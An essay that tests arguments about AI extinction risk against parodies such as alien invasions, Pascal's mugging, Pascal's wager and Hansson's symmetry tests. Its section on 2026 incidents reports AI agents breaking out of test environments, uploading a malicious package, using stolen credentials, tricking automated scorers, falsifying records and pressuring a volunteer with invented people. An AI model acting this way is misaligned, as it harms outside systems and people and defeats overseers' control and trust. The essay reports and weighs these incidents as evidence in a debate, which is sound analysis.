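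One of Hanania's readers pointed out that his method can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose there are ten ways for AI to kill everyone, each with an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Hanania's opening illustration uses the same calculation, with ten objections at 20% each, to put the chance that the doomers are wrong at 89%. The reader's argument is a good parody because the two results can't both be right, and it uses the same arithmetic on premises that are no more invented than Hanania's.

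Hanania's alien example matches the argument about AI less well. Much of its absurdity comes from visitors who can cross interstellar space but can't avoid being caught in grainy photographs, and the ordinary argument about AI has nothing like them. The example is still a fair reminder that extra steps in an argument lower the odds of its conclusion, which should trouble the people Hanania is arguing with, who are almost certain of doom. He considers a 4% chance of doom high enough that some people should work on the problem, and he is glad that they do.

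### People are building AI

The usual reply to all these parodies is that people are building AI and nobody is summoning aliens. The title of BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) is a slogan version of this reply. The reply is good because the difference is relevant and affects several premises at once.

The argument about AI risk has more evidence for its causal route than the alien invasion parallel does. Companies already train AI systems, give them longer tasks with less supervision, and use them to help develop the next generation. An invasion would also require a series of steps, from the origin of life on another planet to a voyage across interstellar space, but astronomers have observed only planets where the first step might occur.

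People also try to measure how fast AI is moving along its route. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. These judgements are rough, but the only counterpart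 for aliens is reported sightings of unidentified aircraft.

Kind notes in *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* that people can shape AI in ways they never could an alien civilisation. Omaar came to think that some action was worthwhile. Six months after her column, Omaar (2023) told senators in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that policymakers could not know which experts were right and would have to contend with the possible risks. She proposed an institute that would develop tests for artificial general intelligence, watch for its arrival and prepare a response. It would be modelled on the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence, which listens for signs of alien life. Although she had earlier used aliens to show that an alarm was preposterous, her use of them here as a model for a modest precaution is consistent with that, since an institute costs far less than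 slowing down an industry.

The usual reply doesn't answer another parallel in the same statement, some people's fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. People did build the collider, and the Earth is still here. But physicists had a further reason for confidence, because cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without harm, and there is no similar natural test for advanced AI.

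Critics also answer the usual reply by arguing that building AI is not the same as building dangerous AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world and were still normal technologies. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, training a new model is no more like inviting an alien invasion than opening a power station is. Answering them would require evidence that AI systems can act against their makers' wishes in ways that might become dangerous, since the fact that companies are building AI doesn't show this.

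### The incidents of 2026

Omaar wrote in 2023 that the people raising the alarm about AI had offered no evidence, "or even explanation", of how the disaster they feared would happen. She was wrong about the explanation, since she had just summarised two mechanisms herself: an AI pursuing its own goals, and an AI outcompeting people for resources. Her complaint about evidence was stronger, because nobody could then cite a case like those that came to light in 2026.

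In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that work through many steps on their own) found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents were mainly looking for clues about the automated scorer so that they could trick it into passing them.

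After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into outside systems, during tests in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

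Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic took back much of this in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers a fourth incident and concludes that the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers edited the evidence in the original transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, then reran Mythos 5 from points in that transcript. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

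Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. These rates are hard to apply to ordinary use, because the tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the environment was fake. The company also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four.

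Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet open in its own tests and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all by Mythos 5. One agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

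Some commentators have made too much of incidents like these. Fortune (2026) published an article in March, before any of the break-ins became public, claiming that three mishaps in three weeks had settled the debate about AIs turning on humans. In one of them, an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, which was unpleasant for the engineer but far less serious than human extinction.

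Others mainly blame bad engineering. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) concedes that people who had warned of such an event can plausibly claim vindication, but argues that the OpenAI models got out "because someone left the door open". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company's neglect of basic precautions and rejects talk of autonomy or intent. They are right that better isolation would have prevented the damage, and Anthropic agrees about its own cases. But poor isolation doesn't explain what a model did after it got out, and a poorly secured power station would not act as Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number.

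The incidents support Grace's three premises unevenly. They are decent evidence that AI systems will pursue objectives persistently, since the runs in Anthropic's cases lasted between 10 and 34 hours. They are weaker evidence that such systems will have terrible goals. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of its four cases, and the agents at OpenAI were mostly trying to pass a test. OpenAI certainly did not intend them to cheat the scorer, so they were misaligned in the ordinary sense, but cheating to pass a test is far less bad than an empty universe. The premise about taking control has the least support. The Claude models relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. The scale of the OpenAI agents' cooperation is more worrying in this respect, though they were still cooperating to cheat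 on a test.

People who expect an AI takeover and people who expect only accidents at careless companies could both have predicted an agent that breaks the rules to finish an impossible task. They would be more likely to disagree about concealment. Anthropic found none in its four cases. Wijk and colleagues did find agents falsifying parts of their own records, but in the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not the staff. AISI's agent went further and edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code.

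All this has weakened Omaar's parody, even though the case for an alien invasion has not changed. To restore premise parity, an updated version would need reports of small alien craft already breaking into buildings on Earth, and a dispute over whether weak locks were to blame. The original parody still works against anyone whose only argument is that experts think the danger is possible and deadly, which is about all the 2023 statement contained.

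## Pascal's mugging and the size of the probability

Pascal's mugging is the usual parody of the claim that even a small chance of extinction justifies large sacrifices. In the story, a robbery victim calculates the expected value of paying the mugger and decides to pay.

### The mugger's offer

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly still refuses, because he doubts that the man has so much money, and the mugger is less likely to deliver the more he promises.

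The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. That is his mistake, if he makes one, because he has named a probability before hearing the promise. Pascal values the money in his wallet as much as one happy day, and a thousand happy days exactly a thousand times as much as one. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

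10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet.

A more sceptical Pascal could have put the probability that the mugger would keep his promise at 10⁻²⁰, making the offer worth only a hundredth of a day. But the mugger could then have promised more. Someone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be will refuse every offer only if the probability they assign falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

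An earlier version of the story shows why the probability might not fall that fast. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. One standard way of setting starting probabilities halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit (binary digit) needed to describe it. Some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions, so a mugger can name one without making his story much more complicated.

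Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the mugger's story, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If he offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), the expected number saved is about 10⁻²⁰¹, and it is safe to ignore him. Now suppose he offers to save a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol of zeroes. Even if describing the larger number takes another 50 bits, the probability falls only to about 10⁻³¹⁶. Multiplying a googolplex by that probability removes about 316 of its googol zeroes.

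Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning about AI, wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He worried that a machine programmed to follow the formula would have no such instinct, and he left the puzzle for philosophers to solve.

### The price of refusing

Most people are sure that Pascal should keep his wallet, but every general rule that lets him do so has awkward results elsewhere.

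One rule limits how good an outcome can be. If no amount of happy life is worth more than a trillion ordinary happy days, a promise with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is never worth more than a ten-thousandth of a day. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates a drawback of this rule. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks like a bargain. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night. Following the rule prevents this, but it means refusing at least one swap that looks like a bargain.

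Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to weigh the size of a prize against its probability has one of three unpleasant features. A reckless theory requires giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. A timid theory requires, at some point, turning down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A theory can avoid both only by rejecting the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

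A limit on value makes a theory timid, and can make your choices depend on things that have nothing to do with you. If the limit applies to the world as a whole, and distant galaxies were full of happy lives long ago, the world would already be close to its maximum value. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then add only trivial value.

Another rule is to ignore tiny probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. This rule depends on what counts as one outcome. An even chance of ten more happy years covers countless slightly different decades, each with a probability below any threshold. Taken literally, the rule means ignoring them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst outcomes whose combined probability falls below the threshold, except to break ties. Their version is still severe,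 because with a threshold of one in a million, you should not give up a penny for a one-in-two-million chance of saving everyone on Earth.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty on claims of enormous influence. Very few people can ever decide the fate of N others, so the starting probability that you are one of them should be roughly proportional to 1/N. This penalty cancels the N in the mugger's promise, so he gains nothing by naming a bigger number. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky illustrates the drawback with a mugger who tears open the sky to prove his powers. The victim still has to say that there isn't enough evidence, because no human experience could be strong enough to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. A physicist who followed the rule would also have to reject a simple theory that fitted all the data if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.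 The penalty causes fewer problems when the numbers are much smaller, though still astronomical, and Yudkowsky reluctantly concluded that he had no better candidate.

One can also accept the mugger's logic. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, asks whether to spend $2,000 on saving one person from malaria for certain, or on research with perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. His intuition is against the research, but he defends the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can beat any modest certainty, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of them makes the right choice depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He also doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable, citing research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1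 in a million. But Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness of this kind about tiny chances ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite good, as in Pascal's original wager on the existence of God.

Given Wilkinson's arguments, paying the mugger is a little less clearly absurd than blaming heroin addiction on water. Still, anyone who would refuse to pay has to reject some step in the mugger's reasoning, even if they don't know which, and so can't use the same reasoning to raise money for AI safety.

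### The parody against AI risk

Dylan Matthews used the mugging in this way in a 2015 article for Vox, which Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, excerpts. Matthews had spent a weekend at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. People there told him that even a very, very small chance of reducing the risk from AI mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Matthews replied with a wizard who says that humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Set out in full, the two arguments are these:

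| The argument from astronomical stakes | The mugging parody |
|---|---|
| If humanity survives, 10⁵² people may live in the future. | If humanity survives, 10⁵² people may live in the future. |
| There is some chance, however small, that a gift to AI safety research will prevent extinction. | There is some chance, however small, that a gift to the wizard will prevent extinction. |
| The option with the higher expected value is better, however small the probabilities. | The option with the higher expected value is better, however small the probabilities. |
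| So giving to AI safety research is better than giving to the poor. | So giving to the wizard is better than giving to the poor. |

If the wizard has one chance in 10²⁰ of telling the truth, the $10 saves 10³² lives in expectation. The parody satisfies premise parity because the premise in the second row is only that the chance is above zero in each case. Researchers are surely far more likely to succeed than wizards, but the size of the probability doesn't matter in this argument. A defender who appeals to it has switched to a different argument and has to estimate the researchers' chances.

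Pascal's mugging doesn't have to involve magic, so objecting to the magic doesn't help. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint from a descendant of Pascal, using only plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

Matthews also complained that people make up the probabilities. He doubted that anyone could tell whether a $1,000 donation cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that 10⁻⁶⁶ is not a serious estimate. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when he is hit at the same moment by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb, on the day of a tied presidential election, with a second winning lottery ticket in his pocket. Alexander put the probability of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵,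 ten times Matthews's lower figure.

Alexander is right that people can't add zeroes to a probability estimate without justifying them. But ruling out 10⁻⁶⁶ does not rule out 10⁻¹⁷, which is still far too small to estimate sensibly. He also wrote that people worried about AI seldom use the argument from astronomical stakes, though Matthews had evidently met several who did.

### High stakes do not make a probability low

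Yudkowsky had complained about this use of Pascal's name years earlier, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). When he mentioned that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, could give someone a thousand extra years of life, people would ask whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He thought they were reasoning that the payoff is large, so the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, so the probability is tiny and the idea isn't worth thinking about. But the fact that an argument would work with a tiny probability doesn't show that the probability is tiny. He argued that the original wager fails because its probability is tiny and because rival gods would punish the same belief, and that neither fault comes from the size of the reward.

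A large payoff counts against a claim when the person making the claim chose the number. Pascal's mugger can promise any figure he likes and has a strong incentive to choose a huge one. The eight billion people in arguments about AI risk are the world's population, a figure nobody chose to make AI sound important.

Words like "remote" can make the same mistake harder to notice. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky recalls the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions. Fermi called them a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%.

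The reply needs a probability to go with it, and Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, supplied one. He described what someone working on AI safety might believe:

- There is a 10% chance that people will create a superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30% chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem.
- Five suitable people working on it for their whole careers would raise the odds of a solution by 1% of that 30%.

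Multiplying these gives 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03% for the team. Each member's share is 0.006%, about 1 in 17,000. The calculation does not involve future generations.

Wiblin says it is completely reasonable to find these numbers too optimistic, and some are now out of date. He defended the third number by saying that five more people would increase the 2015 effort by 20%, which implies a field of about 25. The field is far larger today, so one more person probably adds less, but 10% now looks low for superintelligence within a century. Even if each person's share were a hundred times smaller, it would be about 1 in 1.7 million, which is ten orders of magnitude larger than any probability Alexander and Matthews were arguing about.

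He compares this with voting, as he had done at greater length in an earlier piece, *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. There he put the chance that one campaign volunteer swings a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue about whether campaigning is worth the trouble, but nobody dismisses it as a mugging. The comparison shows that a small chance of a large effect can be an ordinary reason to act, but not that AI safety work has such a chance. Past elections give some idea of how often a few votes decide the result, while no such record supports Wiblin's 30% and 1%.

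One dissatisfied commenter replied that most of the arguments they heard for reducing existential risk relied on Bostrom-style arithmetic about the far future. Another called such arithmetic a fallback for answering people who think the work will almost certainly fail, and advised against relying on it. That seems like good advice, since listeners may reasonably suspect that a speaker who uses the fallback has no stronger argument.

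### God's coin

A shorter reply to the parody is that the risk itself is high. People who work in AI safety often put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that even 1% is an ordinary probability, about the chance that a given person has red hair. Freitas-Groff also relied on estimates of the probability of the catastrophe itself to conclude that AI risk is not a mugging.

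The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply is a mistake. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He asks us to suppose everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails.

A stranger in a dark alley says that he can make the coin land heads, and will do so in return for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is only one in N, where N is an absurdly large number. He reminds you that if the coin lands tails, ten times N people will go to hell. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be one, because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a 50% chance of happening.

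Obviously you should keep your wallet. The 50% is the chance of disaster if you do nothing, and your decision depends on how much that chance would change if you paid:

probability of making a difference = P(disaster if you don't act) − P(disaster if you do).

The chance of hell starts at one half, and paying the stranger lowers it by only 1/(2N), a tiny amount. Similarly, someone could be 90% sure that AI will kill everyone and have no way to affect whether it does. Wiblin's calculation avoids the mistake because he keeps multiplying until he reaches the effect of one person's contribution.

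Thornley still thinks that AI safety is not a mugging, because an individual's chance of making a difference is, in his view, high enough. He argues that the future of AI is unsettled and that, by his count, nearly everyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is weaker than his main point, because a chain of acquaintances connects most people to the head of any large organisation, and most have no influence there. If each of four links passes on a useful idea one time in a hundred, the chance that it arrives is 1 in 100 million, and the person who receives it still has to act.

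His correction also matters less for governments than for individuals. A government deciding whether to regulate AI companies can affect the risk far more than any one donor can. If the risk is high, it is reasonable to assume some policy would lower it noticeably, though supporters of regulation should still say which one.

A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* raised a different probability, the chance that the vast future population will ever exist. If extinction this century is likely, that future is less likely, so a high estimate of the risk weakens any argument that depends on 10⁵² descendants. The effect is small, since a 50% risk only halves their expected number, but it is odd that people answer a complaint about those descendants by citing a high risk.

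### A one-in-a-million chance

Suppose that a project costing $1 million has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill all eight billion people alive. In expectation it saves

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives.

For comparison, Wilkinson cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented one young child's death for about every $3,710 it received. At that price, $1 million saves about 270 lives. The AI project has about thirty times the expected value, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

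If only present lives count, the malaria charity saves more lives than the project unless the project's chance of success is at least about 1 in 30 million. Supporters have to defend that fairly demanding estimate, so the argument isn't a mugging, though it might feel like one. If the calculation includes 10⁵² future people, the project would still come out ahead at a probability of 10⁻⁴⁹, so the argument hardly depends on any estimate at all.

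People also regularly act on one-in-a-million chances. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who note that the risk of death is about one in a million for every 35 miles of cycling or 500 miles of driving, and that wearing a helmet or a seatbelt is not fanatical. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, adds that people routinely insure against risks of this size, and proposes that nobody should raise the worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is one in a million or higher.

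Someone might object that a seatbelt guards against small risks that add up, to a total of about 1 in 1,000 for a person who drives 10,000 miles a year for fifty years. But the chances of useful projects can add up too. If a thousand projects each lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, together they lower it by about 1 in 1,000. By contrast, if everyone on Earth each paid a mugger with the odds that Bostrom's Pascal gave, the chance that even one mugger would keep his promise would still be less than one in a million.

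The comparison with driving is weaker on evidence, because the figure for driving comes from accident records, while the figure for the AI project is a guess. If the true chance is one in a billion, the project saves eight lives in expectation and the malaria charity is much better. Such guesses also tend to be too high, because donors pick the project that looks best, and a project can look best because of an error in its favour. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this point about speculative plans in general. The figure of 8,000 lives also ignores any chance that the project makes a catastrophe more likely.

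These are reasons to check the estimate, as one would with an ordinary charity, but they don't make the project a mugging. The parody does refute the reasoning of a donor who thinks a gift has one chance in 10³⁰ of helping but gives anyway because of the 10⁵² future people at stake, unless the donor, like Wilkinson, also accepts the mugger's logic. It doesn't apply to a government that expects a new safety rule to cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. In expectation, that rule would save eight million people now alive, and its opponents would have to argue that it won't work, that it costs too much or that the risk was never 1%.

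## Imagined catastrophes that point in opposite directions

Opponents of an AI safety rule can also reply that the rule itself might cause a catastrophe, perhaps by delaying a medical AI that could have stopped the next plague. This reply uses the same reasoning as the rule's supporters, that a possible disaster needs to be prevented, but reaches the opposite recommendation. We can call this kind of parody a reversal.

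If the same reasoning supports both building a dam and not building it, the reasoning is no guide to anyone, whichever choice is right.

### Pascal's wager and the other gods

The best-known reversal is a reply to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who argued that it is in a person's own interest to believe in God. If God exists, believers gain eternal bliss. If not, they lose little more than some early Sunday mornings, as Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, puts it. Let p be the probability that God exists and c the small cost of believing. Then

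EV(believing) = p × ∞ − c = ∞.

The result is the same whether p is one half or one in a trillion, so Pascal needs only the possibility that God exists.

Critics answer that other gods are possible too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a "perverse master" who punishes the people who wager on him and rewards those who don't. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe a god with better motives, who rewards people for fitting their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes anyone who believes in order to avoid future harm. That god would punish exactly the person who took Pascal's advice. If such a god has probability q, then

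EV(believing) = p × ∞ − q × ∞ − c,

which has no defined value. It doesn't help Pascal to say that his God is far likelier than a perverse one, because infinity minus infinity is undefined however small q is, as long as it is above zero.

A defender of the wager might count only the gods that people have actually worshipped, which excludes the perverse master, whom a philosopher invented for the argument. But many real religions promise bliss to their own believers and eternal punishment to everyone else, as *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out, so the wager still doesn't show which one to follow. It might still favour having some religion over having none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the rival source of infinite reward could be a supreme pleasure machine instead of a god. The machine would reward everyone regardless of belief, so unbelief would also have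 infinite expected value.

The objection to the wager works even without the rival. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Rendall quotes, observes that someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer. Even a small chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so going for a hamburger is as good a bet as going to church.

### The precautionary principle

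The philosopher Neil Manson used the same device in 2002 against one form of the precautionary principle. Roughly, the principle is that taking precautions now is better than dealing with serious harm to health or the environment later. The countries around the North Sea adopted a version in 1987 as a guide to regulating pollutants, and the principle has since greatly influenced European policy.

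According to Manson's analysis, which Turner and Hartzell summarise, every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, how much people must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy. Manson attacked the version he called the "catastrophe principle". Here the damage is catastrophic, and the link only has to be possible for all anyone knows. With an example of Manson's that Rendall repeats, the target and the reversal look like this:

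| The catastrophe argument | Manson's reversal |
|---|---|
| If a course of action might lead to a catastrophe, people should not take it. | If a course of action might lead to a catastrophe, people should not take it. |
| For all anyone knows, keeping greenhouse gas emissions high might lead to a catastrophe. | For all anyone knows, cutting emissions might lead to a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist regimes and a nuclear war. |
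| So people should not keep emissions high. | So people should not cut emissions. |

Both premises in the middle row are true, because it takes very little for something to be possible. Together with the premise above them, they imply that we must neither keep emissions high nor cut them. Anyone who accepts the catastrophe principle therefore has to amend it or give it up. Manson's argument comes close to a strict *reductio ad absurdum*, because the principle's own standard of evidence leads to two instructions that nobody can follow together.

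The argument does not show that cutting emissions is as dangerous as keeping them high. Rendall replies that human extinction would be enormously bad but not infinitely bad, so, unlike in Pascal's wager, probabilities still matter. Suppose that cutting emissions lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a*, through a cooler climate, and raises it by *b*, through depression and war. If the catastrophe would cost V, the expected gain from cutting is

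aV − bV = (a − b)V.

Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and they have good evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how wind farms would cause nuclear war, so *a* is probably much larger than *b*. Rendall also makes up some reversals in favour of pollution, which are possible but give no reason to burn more coal. If the American government burned as much fossil fuel as it could, angry voters might elect the country's first Green government, or kindly aliens might save the planet.

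Supporters of precaution can avoid Manson's objection by requiring more than a bare possibility. Turner and Hartzell warn that if supporters require too much, the principle will no longer apply where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it. Turner and Hartzell are right that it is hard to say how much evidence is enough, but people often act sensibly without an exact threshold. A doctor who sees a suspicious shadow on a scan orders a biopsy without first deciding what probability of cancer would justify one.

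Some reversals would meet a fairly demanding threshold too. Many people oppose nuclear power because it could cause a catastrophic accident. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that a nation without nuclear power is likely to rely on fossil fuels, which contribute to global warming. This reversal assumes only that people will keep using electricity and get it from the other kinds of power station they know how to build, neither of which is unlikely. Opponents of nuclear power therefore have to compare the two dangers, though the reversal doesn't prove that nuclear power is safer.

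### Hansson's two tests

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has turned the search for reversals into a procedure. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), an article about nanotechnology, he uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that relies only on what might happen. In its negative form, the argument is that A can lead to B, B should not happen, and therefore nobody should do A.

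Such arguments can be good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should obviously put it down, since he has nothing to gain by firing. The same kind of argument is less persuasive against tiny devices that deliver drugs inside the body. They might turn out to be toxic, but they might also cure people whom existing treatments can't.

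The trouble is that anyone can produce mere possibility arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war. People therefore tend to consider only the possibilities that somebody has brought to their attention, or those that suit the view they already hold. Hansson proposes two symmetry tests, which check whether an equally plausible possibility undermines the advice:

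- Alternative effects: look for an opposite effect of the same action that is no less plausible than the feared one and matters at least as much.
- Alternative causes: ask whether the feared outcome, or one at least as bad, is no less plausible if people don't take the action.

If either search succeeds, the original argument fails. Hansson adds in a note that two equally important possibilities only cancel out, so the reversal gives no reason to go ahead with the action either. "No less plausible" covers possibilities that nobody can tell apart, and he excludes cases where there is evidence about the probabilities, such as accident statistics.

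The claim that the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine may cause autism shows how the tests work. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson traces the claim to a 1998 article that relied on falsified data. Activists still say that the vaccine might cause autism, and scientists can't rule this out with absolute certainty. But they can't rule out that the vaccine protects against autism either, so the argument fails the test of alternative effects. It also fails the test of alternative causes, because scientists can't rule out with absolute certainty that riding a merry-go-round or eating ice cream with strawberries causes autism.

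The activists could rescue their argument by finding evidence against the vaccine in particular. Researchers who looked for such evidence found autism equally common among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. There is good evidence for a benefit, however, since the vaccine protects against measles, which can lead to a deadly brain disease.

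Other arguments withstand parody once someone adds evidence. In a dialogue by Hansson, a smoker is told that cigarettes can kill him and answers that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The other speaker replies that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking, and the smoker has no such figure for eggs.

Hansson returned to the tests in *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis* (2016), a collection on reasoning about uncertainty. In another chapter, *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) calls symmetry arguments weak and preliminary because fuller considerations will make them obsolete. This is fair, but hardly an objection to Hansson, who offers the tests as a way to discard bad arguments so that people can examine the rest in detail.

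### Reversals about AI

The simplest argument from possibility about AI is that an advanced system could kill everyone, so nobody should build one. It fails the test of alternative effects because an advanced system could also save everyone, for example by designing a vaccine in time to stop an engineered plague.

The enthusiasts' argument that companies should press ahead with AI because it could cure cancer is no better. Hansson considers a similar claim, that nanotechnology could provide cheap ways to take the salt out of seawater. He answers that without a credible outline of the solution, nobody knows whether it will come from nanotechnology or another field, such as biotechnology. Likewise, the enthusiasts need to explain how AI would cure cancer sooner than other research would.

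Most serious people on either side do more than describe a possible catastrophe. Katja Grace's three premises are reasons to think that building AI makes catastrophe more likely, and the break-ins of 2026 modestly support some of them. A reversal needs comparable support, and the familiar ones vary a good deal in how much they have.

One imagined catastrophe is that slowing AI development would delay cures, and people would die as a result. This has some support, since people are dying of diseases that better medicine could treat. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI will produce a cure, and a five-year pause would delay it by five years, the pause would lead to 50 million deaths, or about 0.6% of the world's population. It would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The calculation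 generously treats the cure as certain, but it leaves out other diseases and future generations. Two people can accept the arithmetic and still disagree about the pause if one thinks it would lower the risk by five percentage points and the other thinks it would lower it by a hundredth of a point.

A pause could also leave people without AI's protection when some other disaster strikes. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, for example, hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, so the chance of one during a five-year pause is about 1 in 20 million. An engineered pandemic is a much more serious worry. But an AI able to design a vaccine might also help somebody design the virus, so it is unclear whether this danger is a reason for or against a pause.

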